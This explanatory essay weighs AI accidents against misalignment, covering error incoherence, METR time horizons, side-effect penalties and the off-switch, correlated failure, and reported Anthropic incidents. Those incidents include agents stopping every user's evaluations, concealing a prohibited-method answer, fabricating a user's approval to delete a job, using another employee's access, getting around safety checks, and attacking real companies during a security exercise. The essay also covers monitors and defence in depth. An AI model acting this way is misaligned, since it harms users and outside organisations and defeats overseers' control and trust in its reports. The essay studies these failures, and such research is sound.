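Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions but tended to make less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In the curve experiment, bias fell much faster than variance as models grew. The researchers interpret this as models learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently.

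Averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, as statistical theory predicts. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email. Letting models reason for longer helped slightly.

From this, Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. If they are right, accidents deserve a larger share of attention than an agenda built around power-seeking would give them. But they most recommend research on reward hacking and badly specified goals, because poorly chosen training goals could still produce repeated errors.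 Reward hacking has been part of the accident agenda since 2016, and it also interests people who worry about power-seeking.

### Fewer errors, but a more random mix

A model can have a higher error incoherence than another and still be far better. On a single pass-or-fail task, for example, error incoherence equals the success rate, *p*. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the total error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the total error gives *p*.

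The table compares two imaginary agents, each with the same chance of success on every task.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 20% | 90% |
| Squared bias | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Total error | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Error incoherence | 20% | 90% |

The newer agent fails only an eighth as often, and both the random and the repeated parts of its error are smaller. But the repeated part has shrunk much faster, so incoherence, the random share of the error, has risen from 20% to 90%. The link between success rate and incoherence is looser when success rates vary between tasks, so better models won't always be more incoherent. A rise in incoherence alone doesn't show whether a model has become more or less dangerous.

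### The dispute over "incoherence"

RobertM's LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* sharply criticised the paper's first version for using a technical definition of incoherence and then drawing conclusions that depended on the everyday meaning. He imagined a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. By the paper's definition, the model's errors are almost completely incoherent, but they are so small that it could pursue a goal against human interests very effectively. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

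He also thought that the first version overstated the results on model size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. The small models in the curve experiment had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had different goals, so he saw little in the experiment that applied to a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals. His most important objection for people who worry about power-seeking was that an AI hiding its aims would give friendly answers while people were measuring it. Its few errors might look random, and the study would classify it as incoherent.

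A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that the team agreed with some of these points. The co-author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured, and conceded that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". The blog post originally called the results evidence that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and the revised post calls them "a piece of evidence". The revised post also describes the link with task length as the team's most robust finding, and says the method can reveal only a limited amount about hidden objectives. The paper's abstract still includes the main forecast.

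One commenter defended the paper by noting that many people who fear an AI takeover expect an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions do. Such an AI would competently pursue the wrong goal, so its failures should usually repeat. Errors that vary from run to run are therefore evidence against this view, though the commenter considered the evidence extremely weak. Another reader pointed out that randomness can be the best strategy. A perfect poker player bluffs unpredictably, and the paper's measure would treat this as a fault.

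A third reader thought the result on length was trivial, because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. But mistakes can become more common without becoming more random. A model that fails a hard task in the same way every time has an incoherence of zero. Comparing short and long answers to the same question also partly addresses the objection, because the difficulty stays the same. This comparison doesn't prove that long reasoning causes random errors, since a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong.

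Two other LessWrong posts also criticised the study. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argued that the experiments don't establish the paper's conclusion even if one accepts its definition. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepted the finding about length, but objected that a single number combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

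Nobody seriously disputes the study's findings that the results of models from 2025 became less repeatable as tasks grew longer, and that making the models larger didn't reliably fix this. These findings are a reason to work on reliability, but they do little to lower the estimated risk of a takeover.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

Those models are now old, and so are some in the Princeton study. A newer paper, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer easily. One shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original question and three variations on it.

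The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variations within a question family. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%, according to Faisal's (2026) *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

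Repetition alone explains much of that drop. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are independent, has only an 89% chance of answering four questions in a row correctly. The researchers also chose their questions to expose failures. At least one of five test models had to get each original question wrong at least once in four tries, so the scores don't show how often a model gets an ordinary easy question wrong.

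Kelly and colleagues highlight twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, including some of the companies' faster and cheaper ones. Given several chances, all twelve solved nearly every task, scoring between 98.5% and 100%. On the stricter measure, their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Testing only whether the models could do the tasks would have shown almost no difference between them, even though some were several times more dependable than others.

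On this test, the strongest models are much more reliable than the weaker ones. But errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols. A company could therefore greatly improve its models' reasoning and still leave most of that weakness in place.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Another way to compare capability with reliability is to measure how long a task an agent can complete at a given success rate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, does this for tasks in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to each agent's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon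 is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both horizons refer to the human expert's working time, and the agent usually finishes much sooner.

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes at a 50% success rate and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. METR corrected a modelling mistake in March, and *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) later gave the 50% horizon as about 12 hours. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had horizons of about 4 minutes at 50% and about 37 seconds at 80%.

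These figures are the best evidence that capability does bring reliability. In three years, the length of task that an agent can complete 80% of the time grew about a hundredfold. On tasks of a given length, such as those that take a person 20 minutes, newer agents are far more dependable. But the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also grew. GPT-4's 50% horizon was six or seven times its 80% horizon, while the ratio for Opus 4.6 in February was about 14. A commenter on *METR time horizons now 10x year* found this odd because the two horizons had previously risen together. METR considers the two trends very similar and expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same pattern.

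Nobody has measured those higher rates well. Extending the February curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about nine seconds, but this estimate is unreliable because it depends on the exact shape of the curve far from most of the data. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. Yet 99% is a low standard for an agent that works without supervision.

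Evaluators are also running out of tasks long enough to measure the most capable agents. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger set as nearly saturated. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

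All these tasks come with clear instructions and automatic checks for success. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The time horizons may therefore overstate how well agents would do in ordinary offices.

The same average success rate can also result from different patterns of failure. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed the mixed tasks half the time, variance would account for only about a sixth of its total error, by the same arithmetic as before. Most of its error on these tasks therefore came from repeated failures. Long tasks needn't produce mainly random failures, though this doesn't refute the finding that incoherence rises with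 length. The repeated failures also don't suggest that GPT-5 had a hidden goal, since the simplest reason for always failing at a task is not knowing how to do it.

### How small errors add up

Long tasks are hard partly because there are so many steps at which an agent can go wrong. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37% (0.999^1000).

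| Success rate per step | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|
| 99% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 90% |
| 99.999% | 99% |

This supports both sides of the argument about capability. An agent that finishes 100 steps without an error half the time makes about one error in 145 steps. To do the same over 10,000 steps, it can make only about one in 14,400. To build agents that work for days, companies must either make errors much rarer or teach agents to recover from them. One LessWrong reader of the Hot Mess paper made a similar point, asking how agents could be getting less coherent when the industry is competing to make them work coherently for longer.

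The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky and that a single error ruins the task. None of these assumptions holds for real agents. If a fatal error were equally likely in every minute of work, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon in February would then have been 4 hours 40 minutes, but the estimate was 1 hour 3 minutes. Some short tasks must have been much harder for it than their length suggests, and some long ones much easier.

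One error can also lead to others. Rabanser and colleagues describe how an agent may record something slightly wrong in its notes and then rely on it in every later step. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became argumentative and made strange declarations of affection during long conversations, so the company limited conversation length.

Agents become more reliable when they can correct their own errors. If an agent makes an error once in 1,000 steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. A programming agent can run its tests, see that something has broken and restore the previous version. Hägele and colleagues point out that such correction is often impossible in the outside world, where many actions can't be undone. An agent's record in programming may therefore be a poor guide to how it would handle bank transfers, even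 if it is equally skilled at both.

Rabanser and colleagues call for more research on how errors build up over hours or days, and on ways to save an agent's state so that it can return to an earlier point. Restoring the files is easier than making sure that the agent's plan and its beliefs about what it has done match the restored files.

How often agents fail in practice will also depend on the tasks people give them. A company that keeps giving its agent the same 20-minute task will see failures become rare as models improve. If it instead gives each new model the longest tasks it can complete half the time, half of those tasks will still fail, and someone may have to check a day's worth of changes after each failure.

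## Side effects and reckless actions by AI agents

An agent can do harm while completing its task. Researchers first looked for a general penalty that would make agents avoid changing things unrelated to their task, and the same mathematics later became part of the theory of power-seeking. In 2026 Anthropic published detailed evidence of agents causing damage while doing real work. People can reasonably describe many of these cases as either accidents or misalignment.

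### Penalising what an agent puts out of reach

Nobody can list everything that a cleaning robot shouldn't break, so the 2016 accident agenda included finding a general measure of side effects. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed one called relative reachability in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). It penalizes an agent for making situations harder or impossible to reach.

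The reachability of a situation is the highest expected value of γ^*N* that the agent can achieve, where *N* is the number of steps the agent takes to get there and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a situation the agent can reach in two steps has a reachability of 0.81, and one it can never reach has a reachability of 0. As γ approaches 1, the number of steps matters less, and reachability approaches the agent's best chance of ever getting there.

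The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with doing nothing. Suppose a room has ten places where a robot can stand and one vase, which is either intact or broken, making 20 possible situations. The robot can reach all 20 while the vase is intact, but only ten once it is broken. If distance doesn't matter, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.5. Walking across the room carries no penalty, because the robot can walk back.

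This works in a small simulated room, but nobody can list every situation that might arise in a real office. The average also weights every situation equally, including those nobody cares about.

Alexander Turner and colleagues replaced situations with goals in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). In attainable utility preservation (AUP), designers choose a few auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with the task. They then penalise the agent for changing how well it could pursue those goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the method in terms equivalent to these:

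Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

AUP reward(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*)

Here *s* is the current situation, *a* is an action and *a*₀ is doing nothing. *R* is the ordinary reward for the task, which the designers may have got wrong. *Q*ᵢ is the most the agent could achieve on auxiliary goal *i* if it took the action and then pursued only that goal. The penalty adds up the changes in these values, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The scale can be the total the agent could achieve on the auxiliary goals after doing nothing.

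Suppose a robot has to cross a room. A shortcut earns 10 points but breaks a vase, while a detour earns 8 and leaves the vase intact. The auxiliary goals are to put the vase on a shelf and to reach a window on the far side. For simplicity, each route counts as a single action.

| | Do nothing | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Attainable value, vase goal | 5 | 0 | 5 |
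| Attainable value, window goal | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Penalty | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Penalty divided by scale (10) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| AUP reward if λ = 2 | 0 | 8.8 | 7.8 |
| AUP reward if λ = 6 | 0 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The two routes score the same when λ is 4, so the robot avoids breaking the vase only when λ is higher. If λ rises above 80, even the detour scores below zero, and the robot stays where it is. Designers therefore have to choose a weight high enough to prevent damage but low enough to let the agent work.

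### From vases to off-switches

In the example, the robot also receives a small penalty for getting closer to the window, because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Penalizing gains mattered in Turner and colleagues' tests in simple grid worlds.

| Test | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't push a crate irreversibly into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
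| Don't bump into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Don't disable the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescue a vase and leave it safe | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Don't interfere with other processes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability fails the off-switch test because it penalises only losses, and an agent that avoids shutdown doesn't lose any abilities. A version of AUP that counted only losses failed for the same reason. Full AUP also penalises gains. It compares disabling the switch with doing nothing, which would have led to shutdown. Staying on would greatly increase what the agent could achieve, so the agent receives a large penalty for disabling the switch.

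The vase test exposed a different flaw. Agents earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. Some then put it back on the belt, because their designers had told them to keep the world close to how it would have been if they had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, and this is what "stepwise" refers to in the title of Krakovna's paper.

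A penalty that discourages an agent from breaking vases can therefore also discourage it from resisting shutdown. Turner developed this connection in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which combines AUP with a theory of the incentives that intelligent agents have across many possible goals. In that theory, an agent's power is roughly the average value it could attain if its goal were drawn at random.

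Suppose an agent can go left, where the only outcome is shutdown, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. Its goal gives each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The best outcome is on the right three times out of four, so most goals favour avoiding shutdown. The best value the agent can get averages 0.5 on the left and 0.75 on the right, so it has more power if it goes right.

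This result concerns agents that choose perfectly, with goals spread evenly over the outcomes. It doesn't show that training produces such goals, which is one reason Thorstad and Tarsney are cautious about predictions based on instrumental convergence. But it does show that research on accidents and on power-seeking can share a technical foundation. The result came from work on side effects, which people would have had little reason to start if they considered side effects a minor engineering problem.

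Two years before the thesis, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the AUP penalty in simulated worlds much larger than the earlier small grids, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. With only one randomly generated auxiliary goal, agents avoided many side effects and completed their tasks with modest extra effort. A random goal can work because an agent that wrecks its surroundings usually becomes worse at pursuing many other goals, including the one its designers failed to specify.

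Researchers still build on the method, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* did in May 2026. But it is hard to apply to a modern office agent. The agent usually works from written instructions, and nobody can easily calculate what it could achieve on other goals after each possible action. Its legitimate tasks may also involve huge changes. If an engineer asks it to delete an old database, the deletion would score very badly on most impact measures. The agent needs to work out which changes the request covers, and a general penalty on change won't identify them.

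### The agent that stopped everyone's work

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released only to selected partners in April, describes several cases in which early versions of the model did more than they were asked to do. In one case, a researcher asked the model to end an evaluation that had stopped producing useful results. The model ended all similar evaluations, including those of every other user, despite specific warnings to be careful about this.

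Anthropic calls such behaviour reckless, a term it uses when a model "appears to ignore commonsensical or explicitly stated safety-related constraints on its actions". It applies the term loosely and generally doesn't mean it to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning. An agent can therefore be reckless in this sense whether it understood a warning and ignored it or failed to connect the warning with what it was doing.

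The model gained nothing by stopping other people's evaluations. In another case, an early version was preparing technical material for an employee and posted it on a public website, which the employee hadn't wanted. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all involving early versions. It became fairly confident that in these incidents the model was trying to complete the user's task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal.

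A few cases are harder to explain as carelessness. One early version came across the exact answer to an estimation question using a method its instructions prohibited. Instead of reporting this, it worked out its own answer and reasoned that the result shouldn't look too accurate. Anthropic found such attempts at concealment in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, and found no clear case in the final version.

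Anthropic nevertheless described Mythos Preview as both its best-aligned model so far and probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients on harder climbs and to more dangerous places. Similarly, people give a more capable agent more access and watch it less closely.

Harm can therefore increase even as the failure rate falls, as in the earlier calculation about deployment. Companies keep giving agents harder work. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its newest model had helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

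### What the destructive-action tests measure

Anthropic built a test to measure the problem, in which a model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects. The model is under time pressure and can't ask a person for help. It fails if it takes a destructive action or gives up without properly looking for a safe solution.

Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, the totals in Anthropic's chart were 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a large improvement, but the totals include ineffective attempts as well as destructive actions. For Mythos Preview, destructive actions made up 0.3 percentage points and ineffective attempts 0.5. Some of the fall from 25.0% may have come from models becoming less inclined to give up.

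The test is also easier to run than real work, since another AI model simulated the computer and invented its responses. The severe incidents had happened in long sessions on computers connected to real networks, conditions Anthropic admitted it struggled to imitate in its automated tests. When the company first let staff use the early versions, it hadn't understood how much risk they posed.

In a different test, Anthropic took records of real coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and asked models to choose the next action. Mythos Preview acted destructively in about 18% to 25% of cases and Opus 4.6 in about 40% to 48%, according to the same notes. These rates are high because the researchers chose only moments when a model had already gone wrong. The test does not measure how often such moments arise.

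The improvement was not steady. In June Anthropic released a new model in two forms: Fable 5, for general use with extra safeguards, and Mythos 5, for selected partners with some safeguards removed. Their *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to take destructive actions and more likely than Claude Opus 4.8. Its actions also tended to do wider damage, for example by changing a shared database instead of one programmer's files. Anthropic called this an apparent regression, although it flagged only 1% to 2% of sessions.

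Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions, or individual model outputs, that the company monitored internally. This figure can't show that the problem had become a hundred times rarer since June, because one session can contain many completions and the September figure concerns restrictions, not destruction. At a million completions a day, a rate just under 0.01% would still mean almost 100 cases daily.

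These violations served a version of the user's task, and Anthropic found no independent goal behind them. But some involved dishonesty. In one case, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job and free up computing power for an experiment. The model made up a quotation in which the user gave permission.

### Signs that the model knows

A person who deletes the wrong file by accident usually doesn't know it is the wrong file. Anthropic's researchers looked at patterns of activity inside a model to find out whether it registers that it is doing something it shouldn't. They call a pattern a feature when it corresponds to a recognisable idea, such as security risk or concealment.

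In early versions of Mythos Preview, features related to rule-breaking and risk were often active while the model did something it shouldn't have, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. In June, Anthropic summarised similar evidence about Mythos 5 by writing that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them".

Sometimes this awareness appears in the model's reasoning. In one simulated test, Mythos 5 lacked the permission it needed to finish a routine programming task and found that it could use another employee's access. In its reasoning, it described this as "ethically questionable" and briefly considered stopping, but it used the access anyway.

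Internal signs of evasion don't always imply that a model considers its action wrong. When a safety check blocked an early version of Mythos Preview, the model agreed that the block was appropriate and then tried to get around it. Internal features related to evasion and secrecy were active. But a tool that translates internal activity into ordinary language indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate, though Anthropic warns that this tool can invent details. Anthropic concluded that the features showed the model knew it was circumventing a check, not that it thought doing so was wrong.

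Researchers then altered some of these internal patterns to test their effects. Strengthening features linked to transgression made bad actions more likely in some contexts. In others it made them less likely, because it could make the wrongness of an action stand out enough for the model to refuse. Patterns associated with positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while those associated with rigour made them less likely. Models also did less damage when they deliberated first.

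Deliberation helps only if the model's reasoning affects its choice. A reminder may help an agent that overlooks a risk, but if the agent has already noticed the risk, it needs to give that risk more weight.

### An exercise that reached real companies

Reckless AI agents harmed outside organisations in four incidents assessed in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each began as a security exercise in which a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Four different models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

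Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of model activity. After discovering the fourth, it scanned roughly 481 million records and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

During an exercise with a fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name, copying user data and deleting records. The model correctly identified the company as real but assumed, with little questioning, that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic's researchers later reran parts of the session with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

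Mythos 5, by contrast, published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then reached a real security company's database. Throughout the exercise it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they weren't. When researchers made that evidence clearer, it acknowledged that real harm was more likely but mostly continued as before. It stopped only when they gave it unambiguous proof that the internet was real.

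Other tests suggested that its belief was at least partly an excuse. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the rest of the session were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. When researchers questioned the model afterwards, it was also more willing to admit possible harm if they told it no outside observer would see its answers.

Anthropic reclassified the incidents as this evidence came in. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it called them misalignment, and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on the model's output. The two faults it identified were recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets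 evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing.

Even so, the company found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise, tried to hide evidence or coordinated with each other. It had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

### Arguments for each classification

Google DeepMind's researchers define misalignment as knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, and they count knowledge that a model has but can't express. By this definition, the internal evidence from Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 points towards misalignment in at least some cases. The agent that stopped every evaluation had received a warning about doing so. The agent that invented a user's approval must at least have had the information that the user hadn't given any, so its action is more like an employee forging a manager's signature to finish a job on time than like a mistake.

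Someone who prefers to call these events accidents can reply that the harm wasn't the goal. The researcher wanted to end one evaluation, and apparently so did the agent. The lost evaluations were a side effect, like a vase that a robot breaks by taking the shortest route. Human organisations call many such events accidents even when a worker knowingly breaks a rule. For example, a driver who ignores a speed limit and hits a wall has had an accident, though investigators will still blame the speeding.

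Part of the disagreement is about what the agent has to know. An agent can know that an action breaks a rule without knowing that it will cause harm. For example, it might bypass a permission check that it believes is faulty, without realising that the check protects a live database and that it is about to destroy someone's records. DeepMind's definition depends on whether the agent knowingly caused harm, so evidence that a model knows it is breaking a rule doesn't settle every case.

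Some incidents are also more clearly accidents than others. The agent had no use for the evaluations it shut down, so losing them was purely a side effect. In the security exercise, however, Mythos 5 tried to succeed by breaking into another system. If it truly believed that the system was simulated, it intended the attack but not the real harm. If it suspected that the system was real and chose not to look closely, the result is much harder to call an accident.

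Some reckless actions also involve seeking power on a small scale. An agent does this when it obtains access it wasn't given because that access helps with its task. Fable 5's behaviour in a business simulation is another example. The instructions threatened to shut down any agent that failed to outperform its competitors, and Fable 5 planned to make a rival dependent on it as a supplier so that it could control the rival's prices. Influence over others was useful for its goal, as instrumental convergence predicts.

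This is weak evidence for the larger argument about losing control. Of the three claims that Thorstad separates, it supports the claim that agents may pursue power because it helps them, but it doesn't show that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. In the incidents that Anthropic studied, the models kept working on their assigned exercises, and in one incident the internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. Its stopping may have been luck, though, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

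A single label would therefore hide useful differences between these cases. Shutting down other people's evaluations is best described as a reckless accident. Inventing a user's approval is best described as misalignment, and taking extra access is best described as power-seeking limited to a task. All three could occur in the same session.

### Choosing a remedy

If an agent does harm because it lacks a fact, supplying the fact should stop it. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 4.7 often stopped once it had signs that nobody had authorised its attack, so clearer instructions about the limits of the exercise would probably have helped. But Mythos 5 kept attacking as the evidence against its excuse grew stronger, so better information short of certain proof would not have been enough.

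Making models more capable, the first remedy for mistakes on DeepMind's list, does not reliably prevent reckless actions either. Mythos Preview did much better than older models on the destructive-action test, but Mythos 5 was in some ways worse than Opus 4.8. A more capable model can find safer ways to finish a task, but also more ways around an obstacle.

If the problem is misalignment, developers need to find out what taught the model to behave this way. Anthropic found one source while training Mythos 5.1. Some practice tasks began with a login screen but didn't provide login details. Models that guessed their way in could earn a reward, so training encouraged them to ignore an obvious barrier. In a later test with similar tasks, every released Claude model tried to guess login details every time, and Mythos 5.1 went further in about 20% of runs.

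The company then checked all the practice environments it used to train models to use a computer. About half either rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. It temporarily removed these environments from future training and added others that discouraged cheating. It had tested the removed environments with weaker models, which couldn't find the shortcuts.

A search for power-seeking could easily have missed this source of the problem, because an environment can teach a model to ignore barriers without teaching it to want lasting power. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a separate check, made before Mythos Preview's training, for environments that might reward gaining resources or influence over the wider world. None scored highly. The two checks covered the training of different models, so their results aren't directly comparable.

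Some protections work whatever the cause of an agent's harmful action. Anthropic believes that the four security incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated from the internet. Isolation that is set up correctly stops an agent whether it is mistaken, reckless or trying to escape. Requiring approval before a deletion also helps, but only if the approval reaches the system through a channel that the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent can supply the approval itself, as Fable 5.1 did.

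Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably blocked the kind of behaviour seen in the security incidents. But some newer monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they too accepted the model's claims about a simulation. People who think the agent was honestly confused may treat its explanation as useful evidence, while those who suspect misalignment will check it against what the agent did.

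The label given to an incident can also determine whether anyone investigates it. The threat model in Anthropic's risk update includes harm that occurs as a side effect of a misaligned action, but excludes "honest mistakes". Under that rule, the agent that stopped everyone's evaluations would concern the safety team if it disregarded the warning but not if it misunderstood the request, although the researchers lost their evaluations either way. If Anthropic had kept its July view that the security incidents were closer to operational failures, fixing the network might have seemed sufficient. Its later investigation found that Mythos 5 was willing to do serious harm in about 80% of runs of a simulated version of the exercise, and that two newer models were willing in about 30%.

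The same approach could help after an accident like the one 80,000 Hours describes, in which an AI agent reportedly deleted a company's production database. Investigators could rerun the session in a safe copy of the system, adding a clear note that the database is live and the company depends on it. If the agent no longer deletes the database, the company should make such information easier for agents to find. If it still does, the developer has to change the model's training. Either way, the company should keep a backup that the agent can't reach.

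## Could accidents without power-seeking become catastrophic?

People who put power-seeking first generally expect an AI accident to break one system while the rest keep working and engineers repair the damage. Google DeepMind's researchers also think mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm. That expectation could be wrong if AI systems are prone to correlated failure, in which many systems, including backups, fail together because they share a model, a flaw or a trigger.

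Accidents can be catastrophic without power-seeking, though a catastrophe can fall far short of human extinction. In August 1975 a typhoon brought down the Banqiao dam and dozens of others in China. Estimates of the deaths range from tens of thousands to more than 200,000. Nothing in that disaster sought power or resisted repair. But a disaster would have to be tens of thousands of times as deadly to kill everyone alive today.

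### How a shared cause defeats safeguards

Suppose three safeguards stand between an AI agent and a dangerous action, and each fails 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a shared cause that disables all three, such as a flaw in software they all use. Each safeguard still fails 1% of the time. The shared cause occurs 0.1% of the time, so all three fail together about one time in a thousand, a thousand times as often as when their failures were independent.

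Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model, after the Greek letter β, which stands for the shared fraction of failures. If each of *n* safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that they all fail together is approximately:

β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*n*

The term β*p* is the chance of the shared cause, and the rest is the chance that separate failures happen to coincide.

| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance if a tenth of failures are shared |
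|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

When one cause can disable every safeguard, adding a third or fourth barely reduces the risk. Halving the failure rate of all three would cut the risk to 1 in 2,000, while reducing the shared fraction (β) from 10% to 1% would cut it to about 1 in 10,000. The model is crude, since a real cause might disable two safeguards but not the third, and nobody can directly measure β for failures that have hardly ever happened.

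The same reasoning applies to methods for keeping AI under control. AI safety researchers increasingly rely on defence in depth, which means using several imperfect protections in the hope that some will hold when others fail. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that this works only to the extent that the protections fail under different conditions.

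Correlation can also change the pattern of harm without changing the average. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use copies of one AI model to check prescriptions, and each copy has a 1% chance of failing each day. If the copies fail independently, about ten hospitals have a problem each day, and their neighbours can help. If the copies fail only together, all 1,000 fail on one day in 100, on average, and none fail on the other days. Over several years, a regulator who only counted failures would get about the same total in both cases.

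Consistency makes an agent more dependable for a single user, but it can add to the danger when many people use the same model, because a model that always makes the same error on a certain input will make it everywhere that input appears.

### Why companies choose the same model

If farmers all plant the same variety of a crop, one disease can destroy the whole harvest. Algorithmic monoculture is the similar situation in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that this can make decisions worse even without an unexpected shock.

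In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. A firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

If both firms use the algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own list, it could often hire that list's first choice, and first choices tend to be better than second choices. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some algorithm that, because of this effect, leaves both firms with worse hires on average than if neither used it. Each firm still does better by adopting that algorithm, whatever the other firm does.

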